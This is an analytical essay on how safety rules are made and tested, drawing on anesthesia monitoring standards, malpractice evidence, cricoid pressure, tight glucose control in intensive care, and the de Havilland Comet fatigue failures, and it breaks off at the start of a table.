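Human error played a part in 82 percent of the incidents, and outright equipment failure accounted for only 14 percent. In the common errors, a breathing tube came apart from the machine, or someone changed a gas flow by accident or picked up the wrong syringe. Inexperience, unfamiliar equipment, poor communication, haste and distraction often contributed. Poor equipment design had also helped cause many of the human errors, so Cooper's team did not conclude that anesthetists simply needed to be more careful.

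Interviews rely on memory, and people may forget dull mistakes or keep quiet about embarrassing ones. The team also did not know how many anesthetics had gone without a mishap, so it could not calculate a rate. The study was more useful for identifying what to fix than for measuring danger, and Cooper's team presented it as a guide to further research.

### Connectors that do not fit

Some of these errors had an engineering solution. Anesthesia machines mix oxygen with other gases, such as nitrous oxide, and a patient may die if the mixture contains too little oxygen. *Patient Safety in Anesthesiology* describes how faulty connectors, gas lines and equipment design sometimes led anesthetists to give such mixtures by accident.

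Manufacturers responded by giving each gas its own shape of fitting, so that a nitrous oxide hose will not attach to an oxygen inlet. This is an action rule for the manufacturer, and the anesthetist doesn't have to remember it. But it only prevents hoses from being misconnected. If a builder has crossed two pipes inside the hospital wall, every connector will fit and the patient will still get the wrong gas. An anesthetist can also turn the wrong knob. So machines also need a device that measures the oxygen in the mixture and controls that prevent anyone from setting the oxygen dangerously low.

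Breathing circuits remained a problem for longer. *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery* summarizes a 1997 review of malpractice claims over gas delivery equipment, which found that wrongly connected and disconnected circuits were the most common causes of injury. Of the 72 cases, 76 percent involved death or permanent brain damage, and reviewers thought monitoring could have prevented 78 percent of the cases. By the 2000s, according to the same article, gas delivery problems accounted for only 1 percent of anesthesia claims. Manufacturers had improved the equipment by then and the profession had declared older machines obsolete, so the low share can't be attributed to monitoring alone.

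### Malpractice claims as evidence

Anesthesiologists also had financial reasons to act. According to Medical Economics, they faced nearly 8 percent of closed malpractice claims in the United States in 1970, though they made up only about 4 percent of physicians even decades later. On April 22, 1982, ABC television warned viewers that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage from anesthesia that year. One patient in the program was in a coma because an anesthesiologist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide.

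In *Looking Back* (2007), Ellison Pierce recalls using the publicity to set up a patient safety committee shortly before he became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). In 1984 he, Cooper and Richard Kitz hosted an international meeting in Boston on preventable anesthetic deaths. The meeting led in 1985 to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), which pays for research and publishes a newsletter. The founders wanted it to be independent so that it could discuss accidents openly, and they brought in nurses, insurers and equipment manufacturers. The heads of two equipment companies, who had a commercial interest in monitoring, became officers. The foundation discussed writing standards itself but decided to stick to education and advocacy.

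Pierce's allies also found a new source of cases. An insurer's file on a closed malpractice claim usually holds medical records, expert opinions and the cost of any settlement. In the mid-1980s the ASA began sending anesthesiologists to read these files and record what had gone wrong. One insurer might see only a few cases of a rare injury, but the study pooled files from many insurers.

*Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) analyzed 1,541 of these claims. Breathing problems accounted for 522 of them, more than any other kind of injury, and 85 percent of those patients died or suffered brain damage. Three mechanisms made up about three-quarters of the 522:

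- inadequate ventilation, in 196 cases;
- a breathing tube in the esophagus, which leads to the stomach, in 94;
- difficulty getting the tube into the windpipe, in 87.

Reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented 72 percent of the injuries. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* identified two instruments as the most useful. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger or ear to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the gas a patient breathes out. If the breathing tube is in the stomach, little or no carbon dioxide comes back, so an anesthetist can find the mistake within a few breaths. The reviewers thought the two instruments together might have prevented 93 percent of the mishaps they considered preventable.

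These are opinions about what might have happened. The reviewers already knew that each patient had come to harm, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. Patients who sue are also not a random sample of injured patients. Still, the claims were what Rasmussen would call a cue. Many patients had gone without oxygen for minutes while nobody noticed, and instruments now existed that would have sounded an alarm.

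### The Harvard standards

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were 3 percent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts (Eichhorn 2020, *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*). Harvard's insurer asked whether these accidents were preventable. A committee led by John Eichhorn, a Harvard anesthesiologist, reviewed past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of the accidents. The committee wrote rules in 1985 and published them in 1986.

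Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1986), in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, called the rules specific, detailed and mandatory. An anesthetist had to

- stay in the room throughout;
- measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes;
- display the ECG continuously;
- monitor breathing and circulation continuously, each by at least one of several listed methods;
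- use an alarm that detects a disconnected breathing circuit whenever a ventilator is running;
- measure the oxygen in the gas supply;
- have a way to take the patient's temperature close at hand.

Most anesthetists already did much of this. But some still left patients alone on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched equipment, and national insurance data showed that even basic monitoring was missing in many accidents. Like aviation checklists, the standards were mainly meant to make experts do every time what they already knew they should do. The committee expected resistance but met hardly any. Eichhorn and colleagues advised other hospitals to copy the committee's process rather than its list.

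Eichhorn brought the unpublished Harvard rules to the ASA's new standards committee, which also read claims files from Harvard's insurer, Washington State and the national study. In October 1986 the society's governing body adopted standards that covered most of the same topics as the Harvard rules.

The national standards mixed two types of rule. The requirement to stay in the room prescribed a specific action and left almost nothing to interpret. Most of the others stated a goal and listed acceptable ways to meet it. For example, an anesthetist had to evaluate the patient's breathing continually, but could do so by listening to breath sounds, watching the chest or measuring carbon dioxide. The committee allowed for exceptions and planned to revise the text as technology changed.

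The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) at first only "encouraged" pulse oximetry and capnography. Eichhorn (1987), in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*, reports that the committee thought it impractical to require such expensive equipment, and questioned whether the instruments performed consistently and whether manufacturers could supply enough. Pierce predicted that hospitals would have bought oximeters for every operating room in the country by the end of 1988. The society made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and capnography later. By waiting, it avoided a rule that many hospitals could not have followed, although some anesthesiologists thought oximetry valuable enough to require at once.

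### Insurance premiums

The ASA could not inspect operating rooms, but insurers and courts gave its standards force. The committees deliberately wrote "standards of care" rather than guidelines. Eichhorn explains that an anesthesiologist who knowingly ignored the standards and injured a patient would certainly lose a malpractice suit.

Insurers also gave anesthesiologists a financial reason to follow the standards. In 1987 Massachusetts approved an agreement that cut premiums by 15 or 20 percent, depending on the type of policy, for anesthesiologists who followed the standards and used oximetry and capnography where appropriate. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes similar arrangements in several other states. A Texas insurer raised its initial discount of 6 percent to 25 percent. Louisiana's physician-owned insurer made oximeters compulsory.

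Eichhorn considers the fall in premiums probably the most important evidence that the standards worked. He writes that premiums for Harvard's anesthesiologists fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991, and that insurers do not cut premiums out of charity. But insurers promised some of the discounts in advance, in return for following the standards, so those discounts are not evidence that accidents had fallen. Premiums were also falling for other doctors. Holzer (1989), in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, announced a one-year cut of 33 percent for Harvard's anesthesiologists, part of which applied to every specialty. He credited the profession's safety work "without benefit of scientific analysis."

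Claims for injuries from lack of oxygen are better evidence. The Massachusetts insurer had received six to eight a year since 1975, but it received only two from January 1988 to February 1990, when the old rate would have produced at least 13. Chance cannot plausibly explain a drop that large. However, patients often take a year or more to sue, so some of the missing claims would have come from operations before the agreement. Unless many anesthesiologists had already bought the monitors by then, something else must also have reduced the number of claims.

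In Colorado, claims also fell after an insurer issued guidelines, although it neither required anyone to follow them nor offered a discount. Pierce wrote in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* that "we may never know the precise reasons" for the national trend. He believed that standards and monitors were responsible for much of it, but he also listed better training, more qualified practitioners and greater interest in managing risk.

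### Malignant hyperthermia

Monitoring standards deal with dangers that every patient faces, but malignant hyperthermia is an inherited muscle disorder that most anesthesiologists rarely or never see. In susceptible people, some anesthetic gases and the muscle relaxant succinylcholine trigger an uncontrolled reaction in which the muscles burn energy, give off carbon dioxide and overheat the body.

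In 1960 the Australian physicians Michael Denborough and Richard Lovell described a young man with a broken leg who feared the anesthetic more than the surgery because ten of his relatives had died after anesthesia. He nearly died too. Their report on this one family showed that the danger could be inherited, so anesthetists could ask patients about deaths among their relatives. But doctors had no specific treatment for the condition, malignant hyperthermia, and in the 1960s it killed 70 to 80 percent of those who developed it, according to the Japanese *JSA guideline for management of malignant hyperthermia in 2025*.

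Chemists first made dantrolene in 1967, and doctors used it to relax stiff muscles before it became a treatment for malignant hyperthermia. In 1975 researchers showed that it could prevent and treat the condition in pigs, and the United States approved it for human patients in 1979, according to *Systematic analysis of adverse reactions associated with dantrolene treatment*. Researchers could test it in pigs without waiting for human cases, which were far too rare for an ordinary trial.

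| Patients | Share who died |
|---|---|
| 1960s, before dantrolene | 70–80 percent |
| Places where dantrolene was scarce, 1985–2010 | 54 percent |
| The same places in the following decade | 29 percent |
| Figures for 2010 in the Japanese guideline | 0–18 percent |
| Patients treated with dantrolene | 10 percent or less |

The middle rows come from *Malignant hyperthermia when dantrolene is not readily available*, which covers 92 cases. All eight patients who got the drug survived, compared with half of the other 84. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of dantrolene, because a patient has to live long enough to receive it. The death rate also fell among patients who never got it, from 56 to 36 percent, though with so few cases this could be chance. Doctors may have become faster at spotting the reaction, stopping the anesthetic and cooling the patient, or they may have begun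 to recognize milder cases. Dantrolene probably explains much, but not all, of the improvement since the 1960s.

The Japanese guideline gives the incidence of malignant hyperthermia as 0.18 to 3.9 cases per 100,000 general anesthetics. A hospital that gives 5,000 a year would see about one case every 5 to 110 years. Its staff cannot learn the treatment from experience and have no time to work it out during a case, so they need written instructions and a supply of dantrolene, the drug used to treat it. The guideline provides a simple algorithm and recommends giving dantrolene without waiting for a definite diagnosis.

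Malignant hyperthermia suits an action rule because it has a known cause and an effective remedy, and its genetic basis doesn't change from year to year. Recognizing it is the hardest part, though rising carbon dioxide on a capnograph or a rising temperature can give a warning. *Rapid Dantrolene Administration with Body Temperature Monitoring Is Associated with Decreased Mortality* (Toyota, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) linked both temperature monitoring and early treatment to survival in Japanese cases from 1995 to 2020. Yet Eichhorn calls the temperature standard the "fuzziest" of the original American standards, since it required a measurement only when someone intended, expected or suspected a change.

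### Evidence for the monitoring standards

Eichhorn tested the standards he had helped write by counting serious accidents among fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. Islam and Auerbach report that he found 11 accidents caused solely by anesthesia in about a million cases between 1976 and 1988. He judged eight of them preventable because the patient had not received enough air or oxygen. Only one accident happened after the hospitals adopted the standards in mid-1985.

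The difference was not statistically significant. About a quarter of the period came after the change. If the standards had made no difference and the hospitals gave anesthetics at a steady pace, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that at most one of the 11 accidents fell in that last quarter. Even no accidents after 1985 would have been only borderline significant. A later review covered more patients, and Eichhorn says it showed a more than fivefold reduction, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of everything else that improved.

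Moller and colleagues randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to be monitored with or without a pulse oximeter, and published the results in 1993. Staff with oximeters detected low blood oxygen 19 times as often, according to *Risk factors for postoperative hypoxemia during transport to the postanesthesia care unit*. Fewer of their patients had episodes in which the heart muscle got too little blood, according to *Pulse oximetry* (Islam and Auerbach's summary reports the opposite). But the two groups had similar numbers of complications and deaths.

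Islam and Auerbach infer that any benefit may be too small for a feasible trial to detect. For a trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. If the monitor halves the death rate, the two groups together need about 94 / p₁. In the early 1980s, when by one common estimate anesthesia killed 2 patients in 10,000, that would have meant 470,000 patients. At 1 death in 100,000 it would take more than 9 million. A trial of Moller's size could reliably detect a halving only if at least one patient in about 220 died of anesthesia.

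Those figures apply only if reviewers can correctly identify the anesthetic deaths. Counting deaths from all causes is more objective, but the other deaths make a drop in anesthetic deaths harder to detect. If 1 patient in 500 dies around the time of surgery, and the monitor halves an anesthetic death rate of 2 in 10,000, the trial needs about 6 million patients instead of 470,000.

The rule of three does not solve this problem, because researchers cannot tell from a long run without a death whether the monitor was the reason. Eichhorn adds that after the 1980s no ethical trial could have left a control group without monitoring. Once everyone follows a standard, researchers also lose the comparison they would need to test it.

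Researchers can instead test the steps between the rule and the outcome. Moller's trial showed that oximeters help staff notice low oxygen. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of trials in which oximetry reduced low oxygen by 33 to 67 percent, with no statistically significant effect on deaths. The last step, from severe lack of oxygen to brain damage and death, is among the best understood in medicine. So the standard is well founded, although nobody knows how many lives it saves. The same reasoning can mislead when a step is only assumed, as with cricoid pressure, where an assistant presses on the throat to keep stomach contents out of the lungs.

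Monitors also have drawbacks that this reasoning leaves out. In a study of intensive care units that Islam and Auerbach describe, an alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72 percent of alarms led to no change in treatment. Staff who hear that many needless alarms may start to ignore them.

### Whether deaths fell

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine held up anesthesia as a model for the rest of medicine, stating that deaths had fallen from 2 per 10,000 anesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 to 300,000. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, checked this claim against studies published since 1966 and found too little evidence to support it. Rates of anesthesia-related death ranged from 1 in 1,388 to 1 in 85,708, with no clear downward trend, largely because researchers defined these deaths and collected data on them differently.

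Lagasse also had records of 184,472 anesthetics given at two hospital networks between 1992 and 1999, with colleagues' reviews of each death. The death rate in these records depends greatly on what one counts.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths within two days | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| An anesthetist's error contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,177 |
| The error was a major contribution | 4 | 1 in 46,118 |
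| An error contributed, the patient was fairly healthy, and legal action followed | 1 | 1 in 126,711 |

The last rate covers only fairly healthy patients. Someone could report a nearly tenfold improvement without any change in care by switching from the rate in the second row to the one in the fourth. Lagasse suspected that the Institute had done something similar. One likely source for its low figure was a rate of 1 in 200,200 for deaths due solely to anesthesia in fairly healthy patients. That rate matches five deaths in Eichhorn's 1,001,000 Harvard cases, most of which came before the monitoring standards.

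Anesthesia may have kept improving despite Lagasse's result. As it became safer, surgeons operated on older and sicker patients, which would raise the death rate and hide some of the progress. Better counting can also hide progress. In Australia and New Zealand, the reported death rate rose from 1 in 79,509 in 1997–99 to 1 in 56,000 in 2000–02 only because officials had better data on how many anesthetics people received, according to Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia*.

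More recent studies suggest a real but smaller improvement. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, a survey from a Brazilian teaching hospital, reports that most studies from the preceding decade found fewer than 1 anesthetic death per 10,000, a rate two or three times lower than in the 1980s. Deaths due solely to anesthesia are much rarer. One study of 785,467 patients, quoted in *A Retrospective Study on Canine and Feline Mortality during Anaesthesia*, found about 1 in 200,000.

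Much of the fall in anesthesia mortality since Beecher and Todd's study probably came before the standards. Beecher and Todd found 6.4 deaths per 10,000. *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased?* (Zeitlin, 1990) cites a study from 1955–64 that found 2.16, though it covered different hospitals and included only 15 deaths.

*Practice of standard monitoring during anaesthesia in hospitals of North Kivu* cites reported death rates in low-income countries ranging from 1 in 133 anesthetics to 1 in 1,925. Even the lowest rate is close to what Beecher and Todd found around 1950. Hospitals in these countries often lack trained anesthetists and reliable equipment as well as monitors, so these rates do not show how much monitoring alone would help.

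## Safety rules adopted before the evidence was in

Harvard's anesthesiologists adopted their monitoring standards without a trial, and the standards seem to have been sound. Intensive care doctors later adopted a rule about blood sugar based on a randomized trial, and it may have killed some of their patients. So a trial is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to be ready to adopt.

### A test for premature rules

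A rule is premature if the people who adopted it lacked knowledge that this type of rule requires, and that gap led to harm. For an action rule, the required knowledge includes evidence that the action works in the cases the rule covers. If the gap did not lead to harm, the rule was merely early, like the boiler safeguards that the Philadelphia panel recommended in 1817.

The harm can take three forms, each with its own signs:

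- The rule targets the wrong mechanism, so people work hard at something that doesn't help, or the remedy itself does damage. Outcomes are then no better with the rule than without it.
- People mistake compliance for safety. They follow the rule more and more faithfully, but accidents do not become rarer.
- The rule stops people gathering the evidence that would correct it. Everyone has to follow it, so nobody sees what happens without it, and anyone who breaks it has a reason to keep quiet.

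Compliance with a rule can be a poor guide to safety even when the treatment it requires is useful. *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) reviewed measures that US health programs use to score and pay hospitals. Giving antibiotics on time before major surgery did not correlate with infection rates, and following the measures for heart failure did not correlate with deaths in the two or three months after patients went home. The antibiotics may still have been useful, since small differences in timing may not matter. But a patient who chose a hospital by its score would have learned little about the risk of infection.

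### Cricoid pressure

Anesthetized patients lose the reflexes that keep stomach contents out of their lungs. Inhaling those contents, called aspiration, happens to about 3 in 10,000 patients in planned surgery and is much more common in emergencies. In 1961 Brian Sellick, an anesthetist at the Middlesex Hospital in London, proposed that an assistant press on the cricoid cartilage, a ring at the top of the windpipe, until a breathing tube is in place. The pressure is supposed to squeeze the esophagus shut against the spine.

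Sellick tried cricoid pressure on 26 high-risk patients, with no control group, according to The Bottom Line's *Sellick*. In 23 of them, the assistant kept up the pressure until the tube was sealed in place, and nobody saw fluid come up into the throat. In the other three, the assistant let go early, and fluid came up each time. These results suggest that the pressure works, but by the rule of three, 23 successes rule out only failure rates above about 13 percent. Sellick had also tilted the patients head down, which made fluid more likely to come up, and he recorded whether it reached the throat, not the lungs.

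Cricoid pressure became standard in Britain and the United States, though not everywhere, according to BestBETs' *Cricoid pressure in emergency Rapid Sequence Induction*. Trethewy, Burrows and colleagues wrote in *Effectiveness of cricoid pressure in preventing gastric aspiration during rapid sequence intubation* (2012) that doctors still considered it the gold standard, although only case reports and cadaver studies had shown that it worked. By then there were reasons to doubt the mechanism, because the pressure often fails to close the esophagus completely and may relax the muscle that keeps the stomach shut.

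The first large randomized trial, IRIS, was published 57 years after Sellick's article as *Effect of Cricoid Pressure Compared With a Sham Procedure* (Birenbaum, Hajage and colleagues, 2018). It studied 3,472 adults at ten French hospitals. An assistant either pressed on the cricoid cartilage or pretended to, under a cover that hid the difference from the rest of the team. Ten of the 1,735 patients who received real pressure aspirated, as did nine of the 1,736 who received pretend pressure.

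These nearly equal numbers do not settle the question. The researchers wanted to show that leaving out the pressure would raise the risk of aspiration by no more than half. They had planned for a rate of 2.8 percent but observed only about 0.5 percent, which gave them too few cases to rule out even a doubling of the risk. At that rate, they would have needed about 18,000 patients by the same calculation. The remaining uncertainty is small in absolute terms, though, since leaving out the pressure might cause at most about four more aspirations per 1,000 patients.

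The pressure also made it harder to insert the tube. Anesthetists had a poor view of the larynx in 10 percent of patients with real pressure and 5 percent with pretend pressure, and insertion took over 30 seconds more often with real pressure. Rates of pneumonia and death were similar in the two groups.

Anesthetists still disagree about whether to use cricoid pressure. In an international survey, *Practices of Rapid Sequence Induction for Prevention of Aspiration*, 40 percent of respondents used it, compared with 92 percent in an earlier survey. The researchers conclude that it has little or no value in most cases, a stronger conclusion than Birenbaum's trial reached. Some guidelines still recommend it. The trial excluded pregnant women and children, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

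Cricoid pressure was certainly adopted before the evidence was in, since Sellick's 26 patients could not show that it prevented aspiration. We still don't know whether it targets the wrong mechanism. Adopting it early probably delayed better evidence, which is the clearest harm. Before Birenbaum and colleagues' trial, a review had found only one randomized trial, with 40 patients. Birenbaum and colleagues hope their result will make further trials more ethically acceptable, which suggests that belief in the technique had been an obstacle. But aspiration is also so rare that any trial has to be very large.

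### Tight glucose control

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, tested whether lowering it would help. They randomly assigned 1,548 patients on ventilators in one surgical intensive care unit to tight control, in which staff used insulin to hold blood sugar at 80 to 110 milligrams per deciliter, or to the usual treatment, in which patients got insulin only when their blood sugar rose above 215. In intensive care, 4.6 percent of patients under tight control died, compared with 8.0 percent of the others.

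Many professional organizations then recommended tight control of blood sugar. According to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, they relied mainly on this trial and a second one at the same hospital, in which tight control did not reduce deaths. In the United States, tight control became a quality measure for surgical patients, and hospitals began using it for other intensive care patients. Two American medical associations cited top-grade evidence for it in 2007 and 2008. But *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008) combined 29 trials and found that tight control had no significant effect on deaths, while dangerously low blood sugar was about five times as common among patients who received it.

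The NICE-SUGAR trial, which covered 6,104 patients at 42 hospitals, changed most experts' minds. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reported that 27.5 percent of patients under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9 percent of those whose blood sugar was kept at or below 180, or one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Blood sugar fell dangerously low in 6.8 percent of patients under tight control and 0.5 percent of the others.

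Later evidence suggests that tight glucose control doesn't help, but may not be as deadly as NICE-SUGAR implied. Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues (2023), a team that included Van den Berghe, found no significant difference in deaths in a trial of 9,230 patients. *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined individual records from 20 trials and also found no significant difference.

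| Evidence | Patients | Died under tight control | Died under looser control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surgical unit in Leuven, 2001 | 1,548 | 4.6 percent | 8.0 percent |
| 29 trials combined, 2008 | 8,432 | 21.6 percent | 23.3 percent |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 6,104 | 27.5 percent | 24.9 percent |
| New trial by the Leuven group, 2023 | 9,230 | 10.5 percent | 10.1 percent |
| 20 trials combined, 2024 | 14,171 | 27.3 percent | 26.8 percent |

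The rows cover different patients and count deaths over different periods, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

The way hospitals fed their patients may explain why the first trial looked so good. In the early Leuven trials, patients received intravenous feeding soon after admission, which probably pushed their blood sugar unusually high. In the 2023 trial, doctors withheld it for a week. If this explanation is right, insulin was partly undoing the effects of another treatment, and a rule about feeding would have been closer to the cause. Finfer and colleagues warned that treating a risk factor tests a whole strategy, which may do much more than change that factor. They could not tell whether the extra deaths came from low blood sugar, from the insulin itself or from something else.

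Following the rule also took a lot of work. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* reports an estimate from one hospital that each blood sugar check took a nurse seven minutes.

American hospitals were slow to give up tight blood sugar control. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined 353,464 admissions to 113 US intensive care units. The share of patients in the tight range on their first day was 17 percent before the 2001 trial, rose steadily after it, and did not fall after NICE-SUGAR. This is an indirect measure, because some patients stay in that range without insulin. Cases of low blood sugar dropped by 22 percent immediately after NICE-SUGAR, so doctors may have become somewhat more careful.

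Esposito and colleagues describe a similar failure with beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. In 1999 a Dutch team stopped a trial early because giving the drugs around the time of surgery seemed to save so many lives, and American organizations made the practice a quality measure. In 2008 a trial with more than 8,000 patients found that the drugs increased deaths, so a hospital could have scored well on the measure while putting its patients at greater risk. European cardiologists kept recommending the drugs even after investigators reported misconduct in the Dutch research in 2012. They did not advise against starting them before lower-risk operations until 2014.

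### What makes a rule provisional

A large trial contradicted the glucose rule after eight years, but no large trial tested cricoid pressure for 57 years. The glucose trial, NICE-SUGAR, came sooner partly because about a quarter of its patients died, which gave researchers plenty of deaths to compare. The question had also stayed open, and some doctors still rarely used tight glucose control, which probably made it easier to run a trial with a comparison group.

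People often have to write a rule before they know enough, but they can make it provisional. Four features separate a provisional rule from a premature one. For tight glucose control, they might have looked like this in 2001:

1. Stated grounds: one trial at one hospital, in surgical patients on ventilators, many of whom were fed intravenously.
2. A way to record exceptions: staff log every patient they take off the protocol, with the reason.
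3. A test that could overturn the rule: hospitals drop it if a large trial at many hospitals does not find fewer deaths.
4. A date or event that forces review: the committee reconsiders the rule when such a trial reports, or after three years at the latest.

If the reasons for the rule had been written down, hospitals could have seen that the evidence did not cover their other intensive care patients. A review in 2004 would have come before the two American associations issued their recommendations. The rule would still have been wrong, but doctors might have stopped following it sooner. The US Navy built exceptions and regular reviews into its flight manuals, and AI developers could do the same with their safety frameworks.

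Records of exceptions can make a technique look worse than it is. In the IRIS trial, anesthetists had the assistant stop pressing in 14 percent of patients receiving real cricoid pressure, and their view of the larynx improved in 62 percent of those cases. They also stopped the pretend pressure in 5 percent of the other patients, and reported a better view in a third of those cases, even though there was no real pressure to release.

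### When people depart from a rule

Whether anyone records exceptions depends on how managers think about rules. In one of Hale and Borys's two models, rules are limits imposed from above, so an exception is a violation and workers have a reason to hide it. The other treats rules as expertise that people adapt in use, which makes an exception information about the rule.

Hale and Borys propose a cycle for revising rules that draws on both models. The people who will follow a rule help write it. Once the rule is in use, they regularly discuss with their supervisors how well it works, and the supervisors take problems to technical, safety and legal experts. The organization then adapts the rule and keeps monitoring it. Hale and Borys consider this continuing discussion more important than helping to write the first draft. They offered the framework as a proposal to be tested in the field.

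Without such discussion, managers may not know what their workers do. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes airline maintenance, where supervisors take a mechanic's signature as proof that the mechanic followed the procedure. The mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite missing tools or parts, or too little time. After an accident, investigators find a departure from procedure and blame it. But uneventful work contains about as many departures, so finding one before an accident does not show that it caused the accident. Berman's observations of airline crews support this.

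Dekker argues that people who meet a surprise face what he calls a double bind. They can fail by sticking to a procedure that no longer fits, or by adapting it incorrectly. Others may later blame them for inflexibility in the first case or for breaking the rules in the second.

Dekker's main example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. After the crew reported smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on following the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, and the aircraft became uncontrollable. One crash cannot show that the co-pilot's plan would have worked, and Dekker acknowledges that the crew did not know how bad the fire was or how much time they had.

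Increasing the pressure to comply makes people more likely to follow a procedure when they should depart from it, because they wait for stronger evidence and may run out of time. Giving them more freedom without more skill leads to more bad adaptations. Dekker therefore recommends that organizations study why practice differs from procedure and train people to judge when to adapt. He admits that researchers knew little about how to teach this.

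### The cost of waiting

The main defense of early rules is that waiting for proof also leads to deaths. If tight blood sugar control had worked as well as it seemed to in 2001, it would have saved one life for every 29 patients treated. An intensive care unit with 500 such patients a year that waited eight years for a larger trial would then have lost about 136 people it could have saved.

Suppose that tight control either saves 3.4 patients in 100, as in the 2001 trial, or kills 2.6, as in NICE-SUGAR. Adopting it then saves lives on average if the chance that it works is above 2.6 / (3.4 + 2.6), or about 43 percent. This is only an illustration, because the two trials covered different patients and periods, and nobody knew the second figure in 2001. Still, a doctor who trusted a randomized trial could reasonably have adopted tight control then. By 2008 that was much harder to justify, because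 the combined trials showed no clear benefit.

Defenders of cricoid pressure make a similar argument. Aspiration often kills, and an assistant can learn to press on the cartilage in seconds. These are good reasons to try the technique, but weaker reasons to require it for decades, since it can also make the breathing tube harder to insert.

Hospitals can reduce the harm from waiting for evidence by introducing a rule gradually. ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) quotes a commentary on Niven's study that recommends gradual adoption, leaving time for results from ordinary practice and reviews of several good trials. A health system that cannot train every hospital at once can choose at random which ones start first and compare their results with the rest. This works for common harms, such as deaths in intensive care, but for a harm as rare as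 aspiration, the hospitals that start later would probably see too few cases for a useful comparison.

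## How settled hazards become novel again

A safety rule can stop working if any of the four conditions for handling a hazard by written procedure no longer holds. The warning signs may change, the usual response may fail, or new variants may appear. People must then go back to reasoning through the hazard as it arises, but they often don't realize this because the old procedure is still in force and still seems adequate.

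### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so the pressure difference across its cabin walls was about 50 percent greater than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland used well-established design methods but was "going outside the range of previous experience."

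British rules required a cabin strong enough to withstand twice its working pressure. De Havilland exceeded the rules and tested sections of the cabin to double the working pressure. Both the company and the Air Registration Board, which wrote the rules, believed that a cabin that passed this test would never fail from metal fatigue, in which cracks grow as a load is repeatedly applied and removed. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that fatigue was already known, and engineers were testing wings for it. But until about mid-1952 they did not realize that pressurizing a cabin on every flight might require its own precautions.

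In 1953 de Havilland tested a front section of the Comet's cabin for fatigue by pressurizing it repeatedly, and the skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample. But in an earlier strength test, engineers had loaded the same section about 30 times to pressures of up to twice the working level. That had probably stretched the metal at the window corners and left it compressed afterward, which slows cracking. If so, the strength test had made the section last longer than a real cabin would. The section also ended in a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which altered the stresses there.

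On January 10, 1954, a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurized flights broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline suspended its Comet services, and a committee reviewed the possible causes. It considered fatigue in the wing, but de Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 test cycles had ruled out fatigue in the cabin. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause. The Board's chairman assured the government that modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested." Comets went back into service on March 23. Sixteen days later another Comet, with only 900 flights, broke up near Naples.

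Government researchers at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank and simulated flights by pumping water in and out of the cabin. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real. The researchers estimated the stress at the edge of such a window at more than 40,000 pounds per square inch. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over a wider area. At such high stress, one structure can easily last nine times as long as another built to the same drawings, so failures at 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights were consistent with a single cause.

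The court found that de Havilland had followed the good engineering practice of the time. By the test for premature rules, the strength requirement gave false assurance. It had seemed adequate for cabins that held less pressure, but nobody had evidence that it would be adequate for this one. In 1956 Britain began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

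### Half a century of fatigue rules

That did not settle the hazard. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes a series of later failures, each of which exposed another assumption.

| Accident | Assumption that failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
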